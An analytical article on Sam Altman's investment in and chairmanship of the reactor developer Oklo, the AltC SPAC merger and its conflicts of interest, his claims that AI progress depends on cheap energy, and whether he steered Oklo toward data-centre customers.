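# Sam Altman as investor in and chairman of Oklo, 2015 to 2025

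## How Altman came to invest in Oklo, chair it and take it public

Oklo Inc., based in Santa Clara, California, is developing small nuclear power plants. Two nuclear engineers, Jacob DeWitte and Caroline Cochran, founded the company in 2013, and it was called UPower in its early years. DeWitte is the chief executive. Cochran, who is married to him and now uses the name Caroline DeWitte, is the chief operating officer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, chaired Oklo's board from 2015 until April 2025. Oklo joined the New York Stock Exchange in May 2024 by merging with a shell company that Altman had co-founded and ran.

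Oklo works on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, which is how every commercial nuclear plant makes its heat. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms instead, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity commercially. Oklo's planned plant, Aurora, is a fast reactor, which works without the water that slows neutrons in most reactors, and it can run on material recycled from used fuel. The design has grown from 1.5 megawatts of electricity to 75. Oklo wants to own and run its reactors and sell the power under long contracts, rather than sell the reactors themselves, so it has to raise the money for each plant years before a customer pays for any electricity.

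### From Y Combinator to the chair

Altman has said that he met Oklo's two founders in 2013, recruited them to Y Combinator in 2014 and invested in 2015; the account appears in the announcement that Oklo and his shell company issued together in July 2023. Y Combinator (YC) is an accelerator, which gives batches of young companies a little money and a lot of advice in return for shares. *Sam Altman just took a nuclear energy startup public for $500 million* (Confino, 2023), citing CNBC, also dates the meeting to 2013 but describes Altman as YC's president at the time. He was president from February 2014 to March 2019, according to *AltC Acquisition Corp*, SPACInsider's profile of the shell company. So he met the founders before he ran YC, and brought them into its summer 2014 batch soon after he took over.

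About a year later, in a blog post titled "Energy", Altman announced that he was breaking his own policy of not joining the boards of YC companies. He would chair two of them, UPower and the fusion company Helion, and invest in the early funding rounds of both. He wrote that he had looked at many fission and fusion companies and thought these two were the best. He didn't explain the policy in the post, but an obvious reason for it is that an accelerator's president advises every company in a batch and shouldn't appear to have favourites, as Altman openly did here.

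His reasons were mostly about human welfare. He argued that quality of life has risen through history as the cost of energy has fallen, and that much better energy generation was probably the single technology that would help the most people. He also linked poverty, war, the environment and the supply of food and water to energy. He was confident that atomic energy would power the 22nd century, though he included solar power in that because the sun runs on fusion, and he admitted that he did not know what would power most of the 21st. Plenty of people already worked on solar, but he thought too few worked on reactors, which had advantages in cost, density and predictability. He thought fission in particular was neglected, since it supplied 11% of the world's electricity but new development had almost stopped outside China. Its safety record was so good that when he first saw it, he assumed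 the data contained a mistake.

In a footnote to the post, Altman also argued that conventional technology investors were afraid of expensive, slow, risky projects, and that individuals could back them more easily than venture funds could because of how those funds are set up. Reporting from the same summer supports his view. *How startups can save nuclear tech* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) cited an estimate that 55 nuclear start-ups had $1.6 billion between them, at a time when a single conventional plant in Georgia was expected to cost $14 billion. Founders Fund, a venture firm that presented itself as bold, had put $2 million into a reactor company called Transatomic Power. NuScale, which was further along than most, had run short of money and sold a majority of itself to an engineering firm. Many founders would not estimate when they might have something to sell, so investors could not tell when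 they might see a return.

The post does not mention AI. OpenAI did not yet exist (Altman and others announced it that December), and he added the link between cheap energy and AI to his public case for nuclear power only later. He gave no sign that this link was why he became Oklo's chairman.

### What he owned

The amount Altman invested is harder to establish. He wrote that he joined the "seed/A rounds", the first two rounds in which a start-up usually raises outside money, but did not say how much he put in. Hydrazine Capital, a venture fund he founded, also invested early in Oklo. The fund's only limited partner was the investor Peter Thiel, so some of the Oklo investment attributed to Altman was probably Thiel's money.

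Later filings narrow the range but don't settle it. AltC's *Form 8-K* (2024) records the results of the shell company's shareholder vote on the merger. Shareholders also voted on whether to approve, under stock exchange rules, the purchase of a company in which an insider "may have a 5% or greater interest". The wording is cautious and doesn't name the insider, but Altman is the obvious candidate, and it is consistent with his owning roughly 5% or more of Oklo while it was still private.

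There is less evidence of how much of Oklo Altman owned after it went public. Oklo's 2025 proxy statement, sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, has a table of ownership as of 7 April 2025 that omits Altman, although he was still chairman on that date and left only before the meeting. The table also omits every other outside investor, so his absence is only weak evidence that his holding was small. Oklo's *Proxy Statement* (2026) is more useful because it lists holders of more than 5% separately, and the only one listed is the asset manager BlackRock. If that list is complete, Altman held at most 5% of the company, or about 8.7 million shares, in April 2026, and he may have held far less. At the closing price of $22.68 that Earnings Feed's *Oklo Inc* (2026) gives for 2 December 2026, 8.7 million shares would be worth about $197 million.

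Altman waived all pay as a director after the listing, so any gain he made from Oklo had to come through shares. The three directors who took pay received between $176,000 and $189,000 each for 2024.

### How the merger worked

DeWitte told Confino that Oklo had raised around $50 million in the ten years to mid-2023. Its backers included the venture firms DCVC and Mithril Capital. It had a site in Idaho and a promise of fuel, but no licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, had turned down its application in January 2022 for lack of information. To raise much more money, Oklo turned to a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC).

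A SPAC is a listed company with no business. Its organiser, called the sponsor, sells shares to the public for about $10 each and puts the cash in a trust. The sponsor then has a fixed period, often around two years, to find a private company to merge with. Before the merger goes through, each public shareholder can redeem their shares, which means returning them for a portion of the cash in the trust. The remaining cash goes to the private company, whose owners receive shares in the SPAC, and the SPAC takes the company's name. If the sponsor finds nothing in time, the public shareholders get their money back and the sponsor's founder shares, for which it typically pays next to nothing, become worthless.

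Altman founded his SPAC, AltC Acquisition Corp., in 2021 with Churchill Capital, the SPAC business of former Citigroup banker Michael Klein. Altman was chief executive and Klein was chairman. AltC sold 50 million shares to the public and held $515.8 million in trust by the time of the deal, according to SPACInsider's *AltC Acquisition Corp (ALCC) to Combine with Oklo in $850M Deal*.

On 11 July 2023 AltC agreed to merge with Oklo in a deal that valued Oklo at $850 million before the new cash. The companies said the deal could raise up to $500 million. SPACInsider put the figure at $478 million after $38 million in fees, and expected Oklo's existing owners to hold 60% of the combined company if no AltC shareholders redeemed their shares. Oklo's owners would exchange all their shares for shares in the listed company and receive no cash. Oklo could withdraw if AltC brought less than $250 million.

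AltC needed its shareholders' consent to extend its merger deadline from 12 October 2023 to July 2024, and the request gave them a chance to redeem their shares. Holders of 20.8 million shares, about 42% of those in public hands, did so. AltC's *Form 8-K* (2023) reports that this cost $215.9 million, or $10.36 a share, and left $301.9 million in trust. Shareholders voted on the merger itself on 7 May 2024. This time the holders of just 710 shares redeemed, for $7,457.80 in total, and Oklo received $306 million.

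The companies presented this as strong support from shareholders, saying they had left almost 100% of the trust in place, but that figure counts only what remained after the October withdrawals. The share price may also explain why holders redeemed only 710 shares. Redemption paid about $10.50 a share, and AltC's stock was trading above that, so anyone who wanted to leave got more by selling in the market.

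Oklo's shares began trading under their own name on 10 May and fell 54% that day, from AltC's last close of roughly $18 to $8.45. AltC's original investors had paid about $10 a share, so their loss was closer to 15%. Only those who had bought AltC in the market just before the merger, at a large premium to the cash behind each share, lost the full 54%.

### Both sides of the table

Altman led AltC, the buyer, and chaired Oklo, the company it was buying. AltC's shareholders were better off with a low valuation of Oklo, but Altman, like Oklo's other investors, had a reason to prefer a high one. As a sponsor of AltC, he also had a reason to want some deal rather than none, because AltC was three months from its deadline when it signed.

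The usual remedy is recusal, in which someone else negotiates in place of the conflicted person. The joint announcement reports that both boards approved the merger, but it mentions no recusal by Altman and names no negotiator for AltC. Klein was the natural person to stand in for Altman because he chaired AltC and had no seat on Oklo's board. But he was hardly neutral either, since his side of the sponsor also needed a deal to close. AltC's 2021 board had three other members with less at stake: Frances Frei of Harvard Business School, Allison Green of the investment company SuRo Capital, and John Thornton, a former president of Goldman Sachs.

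AltC's board also had an outside opinion on the price. The advisory firm Ocean Tomo says in *Financial Advisor to AltC Acquisition Corp in Advanced Nuclear Oklo Transaction* that it gave the directors a "robust Fairness Opinion" after studying Oklo's technology, patents and plans. A fairness opinion is an adviser's judgement that a price is reasonable in financial terms. This one has some value, but "robust" is Ocean Tomo's own description, and the firm was also AltC's financial adviser on the deal.

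The vote is better evidence. The sponsor controlled 13.95 million of the 31.4 million shares that took part, so a majority was very likely. But other holders voted some 17.4 million shares, and only 560 shares opposed the merger. Holders of nearly two million shares withheld support from Altman's election to the new board, and about as many from Klein's, while most other candidates had fewer than 7,000 shares withheld.

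The sponsor also agreed that all its shares would "unvest" at closing, so it would lose them unless Oklo's stock reached set prices and stayed there for 20 trading days out of 60. Oklo's previous owners could receive up to 15 million extra shares if the stock met similar targets within five years. Both groups promised not to sell for one to three years, though they could sell sooner if the price rose.

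| Share price reached | Sponsor's shares that vest again | Extra shares for Oklo's previous owners | Locked shares released early |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | none | none |
| $12 | 25% | 7.5 million | 40% |
| $14 | 12.5% | 5 million | 30% |
| $16 | 12.5% | 2.5 million | 30% |

These terms are stricter than a plain grant of founder shares, and they gave the sponsor a reason to care what happened after closing. But half of the sponsor's shares, close to seven million, vested at a share price of $10, which is less than the $10.50 in cash that a public shareholder could have had by redeeming. The sponsor could collect those shares even if the merger made public shareholders no money.

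Redemption was the most important protection for shareholders. Those who distrusted Altman's double role, or thought $850 million was too much for a company without a licence, could redeem their shares for cash, and many did in October 2023. But redemption paid only $10.50 a share, so it could not protect anyone who had bought at $18.

### Was it a good deal?

The case for the merger is that Oklo had too little money to build power plants and wait to be paid for the electricity. Its accounts for early 2024, published as Oklo (2024), show total assets of $14.9 million at the end of 2023 and accumulated losses of $61.5 million. The merger brought in about six times what Oklo had previously raised, and none of it went to buying out the early investors. DeWitte argued in 2023 that a listing would also attract larger sums later, as it had for renewable energy companies that own their plants and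 sell the power, and he turned out to be right. Orrick's *Oklo Plans $1.5 Billion At-the-Market Offering* (2025) reports an agreement with a group of banks that lets Oklo gradually sell up to $1.5 billion of new shares at the market price, five times what the merger with AltC brought in. I doubt venture funds would invest that much in a reactor developer with no revenue.

The first argument against the deal is that the public was buying into a company with no commercial project in operation and no definitive agreement to sell power, as the two merging companies warned in their announcement. The announcement's claim that $850 million was about half the value of comparable deals also came from those two companies, and Altman was on both sides of the merger. The timetable has slipped as well. The companies told investors in 2023 that the first Aurora would be running in 2026 or 2027, and Oklo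 now aims for 2028. A smaller Oklo reactor, built in Texas to test the production of medical and industrial isotopes, started a chain reaction in August 2026, but Oklo does not sell electricity from it.

Oklo's share price doesn't show whether $850 million was a fair price in July 2023, though both camps cite it. At that time there was no plant to value, and much of the later demand for nuclear stocks had yet to appear. The shares stood at $21.23 at the end of 2024 and $71.76 a year later, above all the sponsor's hurdles, but were back to $22.68 in early December 2026. An investor who paid AltC $10 a share in 2021 and held on has more than doubled the money, while one who bought at the end of 2025 has lost about two thirds of it.

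In 2015 Altman argued that wealthy individuals should back reactors because funds would not, and for nine years private investors, including Altman, bore Oklo's losses. After the merger in May 2024, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares and take on some of the risk.

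## Altman's case that AI progress depends on cheap energy, and the doubts about it

Altman did not mention AI in his 2015 post on energy. In a March 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", he predicted that AI would make most goods and services much cheaper, mainly by replacing paid human labour. Energy was only a detail in an example, in which robots build a house using solar power, and he did not suggest that a shortage of it could hold AI back.

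On 11 July 2023, the day AltC and Oklo announced their merger, Altman called "abundant intelligence and abundant energy" the two most important inputs to a great future, S&P Global (2023) reported. He listed them together but did not say that AI depended on energy.

Six months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Altman said AI would use vastly more power than people expected. "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough", he said, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). He had in mind fusion, or much cheaper solar power and storage. He also wished the world would embrace fission.

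Altman returned to the argument often in 2025, in several versions. When he stepped down as Oklo's chairman in April, he said in the company's announcement that the availability and cost of energy, "along with computational limitations", had historically constrained technological progress, a milder claim than he had made at Davos. In May he told a Senate committee that the cost of AI would "converge to the cost of energy". His written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), was more modest, listing energy alongside chips, training data and supercomputers as things AI needs. In September, in *Abundant Intelligence*, he proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and wrote that this would take innovation in chips, power, building and robotics. A month later the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why the industry didn't just make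 more AI chips. "Because we need to make more electrons," he replied, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

Altman often combines three claims: that AI will need far more electricity, that the price of electricity will come to set the price of AI, and that only a new energy technology can supply enough. The first could be true without the other two, because AI could use enormous amounts of electricity while electricity stayed a small part of its cost, and ordinary power plants might supply all of it.

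Altman also had a financial interest in the argument, because his stakes in Oklo and Helion would be worth more if investors believed that AI needed new kinds of power. OpenAI, meanwhile, wanted faster permits for power and data centres. These interests are a good reason to check his claims against sources that don't share them, but they don't make the claims wrong. He had argued for cheap energy on other grounds before OpenAI existed, although he did so in the same post that announced his investments.

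### How much electricity AI will use

Altman argues that AI's electricity use will keep growing even as AI becomes more efficient, because people use more of a thing when it gets cheaper. In his written testimony, he said that the cost of a given AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months and that lower prices lead to much more use. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. The effect isn't guaranteed, because total electricity use rises only if the amount of AI work grows faster than the energy per piece of work falls.

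So far, AI use has grown faster than AI's energy efficiency. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy and has no stake in Oklo or OpenAI, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If each task took a tenth of the energy, those data centres did about 15 times as much work. This is a rough estimate, because they also train models and the mix of tasks changed. The big AI providers reported only three times as many active users, so much of the growth probably came from heavier use by each person.

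Lower prices don't fully explain this, because the models also got better. Growth from simple uses is also limited. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours), less than 1% of what data centres use now. Most of the further growth would have to come from video, long chains of reasoning and agents (AI systems that carry out extended tasks on their own), which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

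In *AI Doesn’t Need More Energy — It Needs Less Concentration of Power*, the AI and climate researcher Sasha Luccioni (2025) doubts that the growth is inevitable. Luccioni grants that Altman's view makes sense if ever-larger models are the best route to human-level AI, but rejects that premise. Some small models match larger ones with a fraction of the computing, and engineers can shrink others until they run on a laptop or phone. Cowen raised a similar doubt with Altman, asking whether superintelligence might need little computing. Altman was sure that much less computing would be enough to make very smart models, but he expected people to want more anyway. In 2025 efficiency improved enormously and electricity use still went up, which supports Altman's expectation but doesn't show that the industry had to grow this way.

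The IEA's central projection is that electricity use by all data centres will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of the world's demand. Altman was therefore right about the direction, but his ambitions go far beyond this forecast. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman’s AI empire will devour as much power as New York*, compared the sites OpenAI was planning with the combined demand of New York City and San Diego. Altman's factory, at a gigawatt a week, would be larger still. Its output in a year would be 52 gigawatts, which would use about 455 terawatt-hours a year running non-stop, nearly as much as every data centre in the world used in 2025. In 30 weeks it would produce 30 gigawatts, which according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* is around a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's.

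### What electricity adds to the price of AI

Altman's claim about price is mostly about the future. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a post from June 2025, he wrote that the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity" as data centre production becomes automated. He imagined robots mining minerals, driving trucks and running factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. If machines did all of that work, making a chip would involve no labour costs, and energy would be one of the few costs left. The sentence that Luccioni quotes from the Senate hearing doesn't include this condition, so it sounds much more like a description of the present.

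Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (1,000 megawatts for 8,760 hours), which costs $438 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the costs and growth of AI, models a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment and estimates its full yearly cost at $8.5 billion ($8.5 million per megawatt). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion and the yearly running cost, including electricity, at $0.9 billion. This leaves about $7.6 billion a year for chips, buildings and other capital, roughly 17 times the cost of the electricity.

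Halving the price of power to $25 would save $219 million a year, or 2% to 3% of the total. Free electricity would save about 5%.

The choice of $50 makes little difference. Epoch AI assumes a price of $83.40, computers running at 71% of capacity, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads. Electricity then costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total yearly cost. The life of the computing equipment matters far more. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Epoch AI's up-front figure is not an outlier. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, implies a little over $30 billion per gigawatt.

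The electricity used by a single user costs very little. In June 2025, Altman said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. At the same price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a million queries would cost $17.

Other costs would have to fall a long way before Altman's convergence arrived. With power at $50, everything else in the data centre would have to become about 94% cheaper before electricity made up even half of the cost. Robots might one day make that possible, but a company that makes scarce chips can charge far more than they cost to produce. Altman's forecast therefore also depends on strong competition among chip makers.

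Altman often promises "intelligence too cheap to meter", as he did in July 2025 remarks reported by Fortune (2025). The phrase echoes Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who predicted in 1954 that electricity would become too cheap to meter. Uranium fuel did turn out to be cheap, but nuclear plants were expensive to build and customers still had to pay for them. Data centres have much the same problem today, because even if electricity were cheap, customers would still have to pay for expensive chips.

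AI has become much cheaper anyway. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, in a September 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of maths, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The costs of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell that fast. At this rate, AI gets 2% or 3% cheaper about every four days, as much as it would from halving the power price in the example. The rate depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year on one set of maths problems and about 24-fold on another.

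Better software accounts for part of the fall. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves OpenAI's models to customers, cutting the cost of serving them by 20%. This doesn't rule out Altman's prediction that the cost of AI will eventually converge to near the cost of electricity, since better software reduces the need for both chips and electricity and may leave their shares of the cost unchanged. But it is hard to argue that cheap electricity has driven AI progress so far, or that a lack of it has held progress back.

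### Speed of supply

Altman's case is stronger if the problem is getting enough power soon, whatever the price. If a finished one-gigawatt data centre has to wait for its grid connection, the owner still bears about $7.6 billion a year in capital costs, or $21 million a day. Eleven days of waiting would therefore cost as much as halving the power price would save in a year. Paying $100 per megawatt-hour instead of $50 for the whole first year would be worth it if the power came a month earlier. Real losses would be smaller, because a company that expects the delay can put off buying chips, but the comparison explains why developers care so much more about when they get power than about its price.

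Many American data centre developers now plan to generate power from natural gas on their own sites because grid connections are slow. The IEA finds that, for a reliable supply, they must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. They are accepting expensive power in the hope of getting it sooner, but the IEA isn't sure they will get it sooner because turbines are in short supply.

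AI companies face other shortages besides power. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, on a timeline of up to six years. It also lists memory and advanced packaging, the step in which manufacturers join memory and processors into a finished AI chip. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. More electricity would not help a company that can't get memory, so Altman's answer to Cowen was too simple, at least for 2026.

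The power shortage is itself partly due to a lack of power lines and permits. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, including renewables, storage and large users such as data centres. It estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. Altman also asked the Senate for quicker permits, and the evidence supports that request better than his call for a breakthrough.

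### Whether AI needs a new source of energy

There are still reasons to want a breakthrough. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and burning more gas adds to emissions. Solar panels produce nothing at night, but the owner of several billion dollars' worth of chips wants to run them around the clock. If demand really grew by a gigawatt a week, a compact, steady and clean source would be very valuable. It might also need to be much cheaper. Altman told Cowen that fusion might struggle to win people over at the same price as natural gas, but would spread very fast at a tenth of that price.

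The forecasts to 2030 don't depend on an energy breakthrough. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that the world's solar output will rise by more than 600 terawatt-hours every year. Data centres would need about 465 more over the whole five years from 2025. Most of the new solar power will go to other users, and much of it will come at the wrong time or in the wrong place for a data centre, so solar panels alone can't run AI. But the yearly increase in output from this existing technology would be more than six times the yearly increase in data centre demand. Altman himself counted cheaper solar and storage as a possible breakthrough, and by that definition his claim comes close to saying that existing technology must keep improving.

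OpenAI (2025) instead compared reactor construction, pointing out that China had 33 reactors under way and the United States had none. This is a fair warning about how little America builds, but most of the Chinese reactors are conventional designs, so it isn't evidence that anyone needs a new kind of reactor.

OpenAI itself relies on ordinary sources of power. Its first large site, at Abilene in Texas, draws power from the state's grid and has gas turbines on site. Epoch AI explains that abundant natural gas and lighter regulation draw companies to Texas. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the Senate hearing, Altman expected more natural gas in the short term, with some help from solar, and hoped for advanced fission and fusion in the medium term.

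The outlook is less certain after 2030, when the IEA thinks demand could exceed its central projection if suppliers clear the bottlenecks and energy-hungry uses of AI spread quickly. New reactors could help meet that demand, but Altman has been inconsistent about whether they would be fission reactors like Oklo's. When he stepped down as Oklo's chairman in April 2025, he called fission "an essential solution" for AI's energy needs. Six months later he told Cowen that fusion and solar would dominate in the long run, and left fission out. Supplying even one gigawatt would take at least 14 of Oklo's Aurora reactors, the first of which is not due until 2028.

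## How much Altman shaped Oklo's turn to AI customers

In 2014, before Oklo turned to AI customers, DeWitte said the founders' target customers were "people off the grid", such as remote Arctic communities that ran on diesel generators. *Small Nuclear Reactors?*, a post on the nuclear trade association blog NEI Nuclear Notes, described the company's plan for a reactor of just over one megawatt for places where electricity could cost more than 30 cents a kilowatt-hour. One of the founders commented below the post that these customers needed power immediately and that the reactor wouldn't have to compete with the grid to serve them.

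Oklo still put remote communities first when it applied for its first reactor licence in March 2020. In its *Aurora Environmental Report* (2020), part of that application, the company expected most Aurora plants to supply microgrids, small local networks that can run on their own. It also named data centres, industrial sites and power plants as possible customers on the main grid. Its case for supplying data centres was that they run around the clock and need protection from power cuts, not that AI would need more electricity than the grid could supply.

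Oklo's first large deal with a computing company was to power bitcoin mining. In July 2021, Oklo announced a 20-year partnership to supply at least 150 megawatts to Compass Mining, a marketplace for bitcoin-mining equipment, starting in the early 2020s (Oklo, 2021). Oklo still has no Aurora reactor running.

AI appeared in Oklo's pitch in July 2023, when its *Investor Presentation* (2023) for the merger with AltC listed "Power the energy needs of artificial intelligence" first among four aims. But data centres were still only one of six target markets, alongside defence, factories, other industry, rural and off-grid users, and utilities. DeWitte mentioned data centres and military bases together when he spoke to Fortune (2023) that month. In September, the customer news in the slides that AltC Acquisition Corp. (2023) filed was that the US Air Force had provisionally chosen Oklo to power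 a base in Alaska, and that the uranium company Centrus planned to sell Oklo fuel and buy its electricity.

By March 2024 data centres dominated Oklo's sales work. Brian Gitt, its head of business development, said in a podcast that he spent 80% to 85% of his time talking to data centre companies, according to the transcript filed by AltC Acquisition Corp. (2024). But Oklo kept its other markets. It signed a letter of intent with the oil producer Diamondback Energy that April, and Power Magazine reported a year later that Oklo was one of eight companies eligible for a programme to put small reactors on military bases.

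### Why Aurora grew

Aurora's planned output grew fiftyfold over roughly the same period, but data centres explain only part of the growth. Oklo launched Aurora in December 2019 as a 1.5-megawatt plant. According to Reuters Events' *Oklo pilots streamlined application process for micro reactor design*, Cochran said at the time that Oklo was licensing the first plant to run conservatively and could raise the output of the same basic design after some operating experience. In ASME's *Beyond the Reactor*, one of the founders gave a more commercial reason, calling the small size "an intentional first step" that let the company test the market and start raising money.

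Oklo raised Aurora's planned output before it had the operating experience. In slides for an Idaho state commission in May 2021, Cochran (2021, *LINE Commission Meeting*) gave the output as up to 15 megawatts, while the NRC was still reviewing the 1.5-megawatt version. OpenAI released ChatGPT 18 months after those slides. In July 2021, Oklo announced the bitcoin deal, which would have needed 100 of the smaller plants or ten of the larger ones.

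By July 2023 Oklo also planned a 50-megawatt version, which it expected to cost less per megawatt. It estimated that a 15-megawatt plant would cost $57 million, including the first load of fuel, once it had built about 20 of them. A 50-megawatt plant would cost $116 million, or $2.3 million per megawatt instead of $3.8 million. Oklo expected the yearly return on its money to rise from 17% to 25%. These were Oklo's projections for plants it had never built, but they gave it a reason to build larger ones whoever the customer was. In 2024, Energy Intelligence's *Oklo Expands Focus Beyond Building Microreactors* reported that demand from data centres had made larger plants more attractive.

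The increase to 75 megawatts in March 2025 was much more clearly for data centres. DeWitte told investors that it was "very much a customer-informed design decision", Utility Dive reported. New data halls, the large rooms that hold the computers, were approaching 60 to 72 megawatts each, so one 75-megawatt plant could supply a whole hall. Oklo also said the change would not add any notable technical or regulatory complexity, according to Data Center Dynamics, though no regulator had yet approved the design at either size.

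### What the data centre companies agreed to

According to Data Center Dynamics, Oklo made five agreements with data centre companies in 2024, all while Altman was chairman. The largest, with the data centre developer Switch, covers up to 12 gigawatts through 2044. Oklo made its agreement with Meta in January 2026, almost nine months after he stepped down as chairman.

| Buyer | Date | Size | What binds the buyer | 75-megawatt plants needed |
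|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinix | April 2024 | up to 500 megawatts | No firm purchase, but a $25 million prepayment | 7 |
| Wyoming Hyperscale (now Prometheus Hyperscale) | May 2024 | 100 megawatts | Nothing; a letter of intent | 2 |
| Two unnamed companies | Late 2024 | up to 750 megawatts | Nothing; letters of intent | 10 |
| Switch | December 2024 | up to 12 gigawatts | Nothing; a non-binding framework | 160 |
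| Meta | January 2026 | 1.2 gigawatts | Terms for prepayment, but no power purchase agreement announced with them | 16 |

The sizes of these deals are a poor guide to their value. Switch accounted for 12 of the roughly 14 gigawatts in Oklo's customer pipeline in April 2025, but it doesn't have to buy anything. Oklo described the letters of intent from the two unnamed companies as "commitments", which overstates them. Equinix's deal is much smaller than Switch's, but Equinix paid $25 million, more than Oklo's total assets at the end of 2023. NucNet calls the deal a pre-agreement, so Equinix had not yet contracted for the power.

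Meta's agreement is the most substantial. It covers a group of Aurora plants in Pike County, Ohio, and lets Meta pay for power in advance, which would help Oklo fund the first phase. Oklo hopes the plants will deliver their first electricity in 2030 and the full 1.2 gigawatts by 2034.

Oklo would need 176 plants to supply Meta and Switch with 13.2 gigawatts. If it opened its first plant in 2028 and then built only for Switch, it would have to finish ten a year until 2044. Because Oklo plans to own its plants, it would also have to raise the money to build them. At its 2023 estimate of $2.3 million per megawatt, the 176 plants would cost about $31 billion, or 100 times what its merger with AltC raised.

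Fuel could be another obstacle. The short seller Kerrisdale Capital, which profits if Oklo's shares fall, argued that the company had no long-term supply of the enriched uranium it needs. Cochran said in the March 2024 podcast that the supply of enriched fuel would limit how many plants Oklo could build in the next decade.

### Altman, the founders or the market

The case that Altman steered Oklo towards AI rests on his position and the timing of the change. He chaired the board for almost ten years, and Oklo told the NRC in 2020 that its board set the company's milestones. From 2019 he also ran OpenAI, so he could see how much computing AI needed before most people in the energy business. In 2014 DeWitte described the market without mentioning data centres, but Oklo mentioned them in its licence application a year after Altman took over at OpenAI. Oklo then put AI at the top of its aims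 in a presentation that carried the name of Altman's own shell company.

Others would credit the founders and the market, since any competent reactor company would have noticed the demand from data centres. The founders had a small, steady source of power that could sit beside its customer, which turned out to be what data centres needed. Gitt explained the demand without mentioning Altman: data centre companies needed constant power and had promised to cut emissions, which ruled out coal and made gas unattractive, while new wind and solar projects could wait five years for a grid connection.

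Altman may instead have had little influence on the strategy but made it much easier to carry out. Oklo was using his reputation by 2020. Applicants for a reactor licence have to show the NRC that they can pay for the plant. On this point, Oklo's *Part I* (2020) mentioned that its chairman was OpenAI's chief executive and a former president of Y Combinator, whose companies were worth well over $100 billion, though almost none of that value was Oklo's. His reputation became far more valuable after ChatGPT, and the merger gave Oklo cash and a stock market listing just as data centre companies were looking for power.

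The timing of Oklo's decisions is evidence against the idea that Altman steered the company towards AI, but doesn't rule it out. Before ChatGPT was released, Oklo had already named data centres as customers, raised Aurora's output to 15 megawatts and signed up a bitcoin company. Altman was chairman by then, so he could have been behind any of these decisions. But if he was steering Oklo towards AI, it is odd that its big computing customer in 2021 was in bitcoin, and that it had no agreement with a data centre company until 2024, when much of the industry was short of power.

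Oklo's leaders have not said that the idea was Altman's. The podcast's host asked Cochran whether she had been considering data centres in 2014. She said she would have to check some old slides, but thought the founders had expected the military and other industry to dominate, with data centres as part of the market. DeWitte described a narrower market in 2014, so she may have misremembered in the company's favour. She praised Altman for bringing ambitious science companies into Y Combinator and recalled that he always urged the founders to move faster than they thought possible, but she did not credit him with finding the customers.

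This omission matters because Cochran had good reason to flatter Altman. AltC's shareholders were to vote on the merger two months later, and crediting the head of OpenAI with leading Oklo to the AI market would have helped win their support. Oklo did tell investors in 2023 that Altman's "unique understanding" of the company and his validation of its technology had made the merger possible, but this praise deserves less weight because the company was promoting the merger to them. Founders also like to take credit for their own strategy, so Cochran's account doesn't settle the matter.

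Even the new emphasis on AI in 2023 is hard to attribute to Altman. By that July, AltC and Oklo had been preparing Oklo for a listing for more than nine months, so Altman's side had plenty of opportunity to shape the pitch. But according to the same presentation, Altman recused himself from both boards' dealings over the merger when the companies signed a letter of intent in January 2023, and Churchill Capital and AltC's independent directors led the review. The public announcement of the merger left out these details. Altman may still have suggested the emphasis on AI, or Oklo's staff may have known it would appeal to investors that summer.

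Rival companies offer a better test of Altman's influence, because several sought the same customers without him as chairman. Aalo describes the 50-megawatt, five-reactor plant it is developing as purpose-built for uses such as data centres and military bases, the two markets DeWitte named in 2023. NuScale announced in October 2023 that it planned to supply nearly two gigawatts to data centres in Ohio and Pennsylvania, six months before Oklo's deal with Equinix became public. In October 2024, Google agreed to buy power from Kairos Power's reactors, and Amazon invested in X-energy.

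DeWitte told investors in March 2025 that Oklo's deal with Equinix "really kicked off the partnership wave" between nuclear and AI data centre companies, according to MarketBeat's *Oklo Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. NuScale's earlier announcement makes that doubtful, although Equinix was better known and paid money up front. Oklo would very probably have pursued data centres under another chairman.

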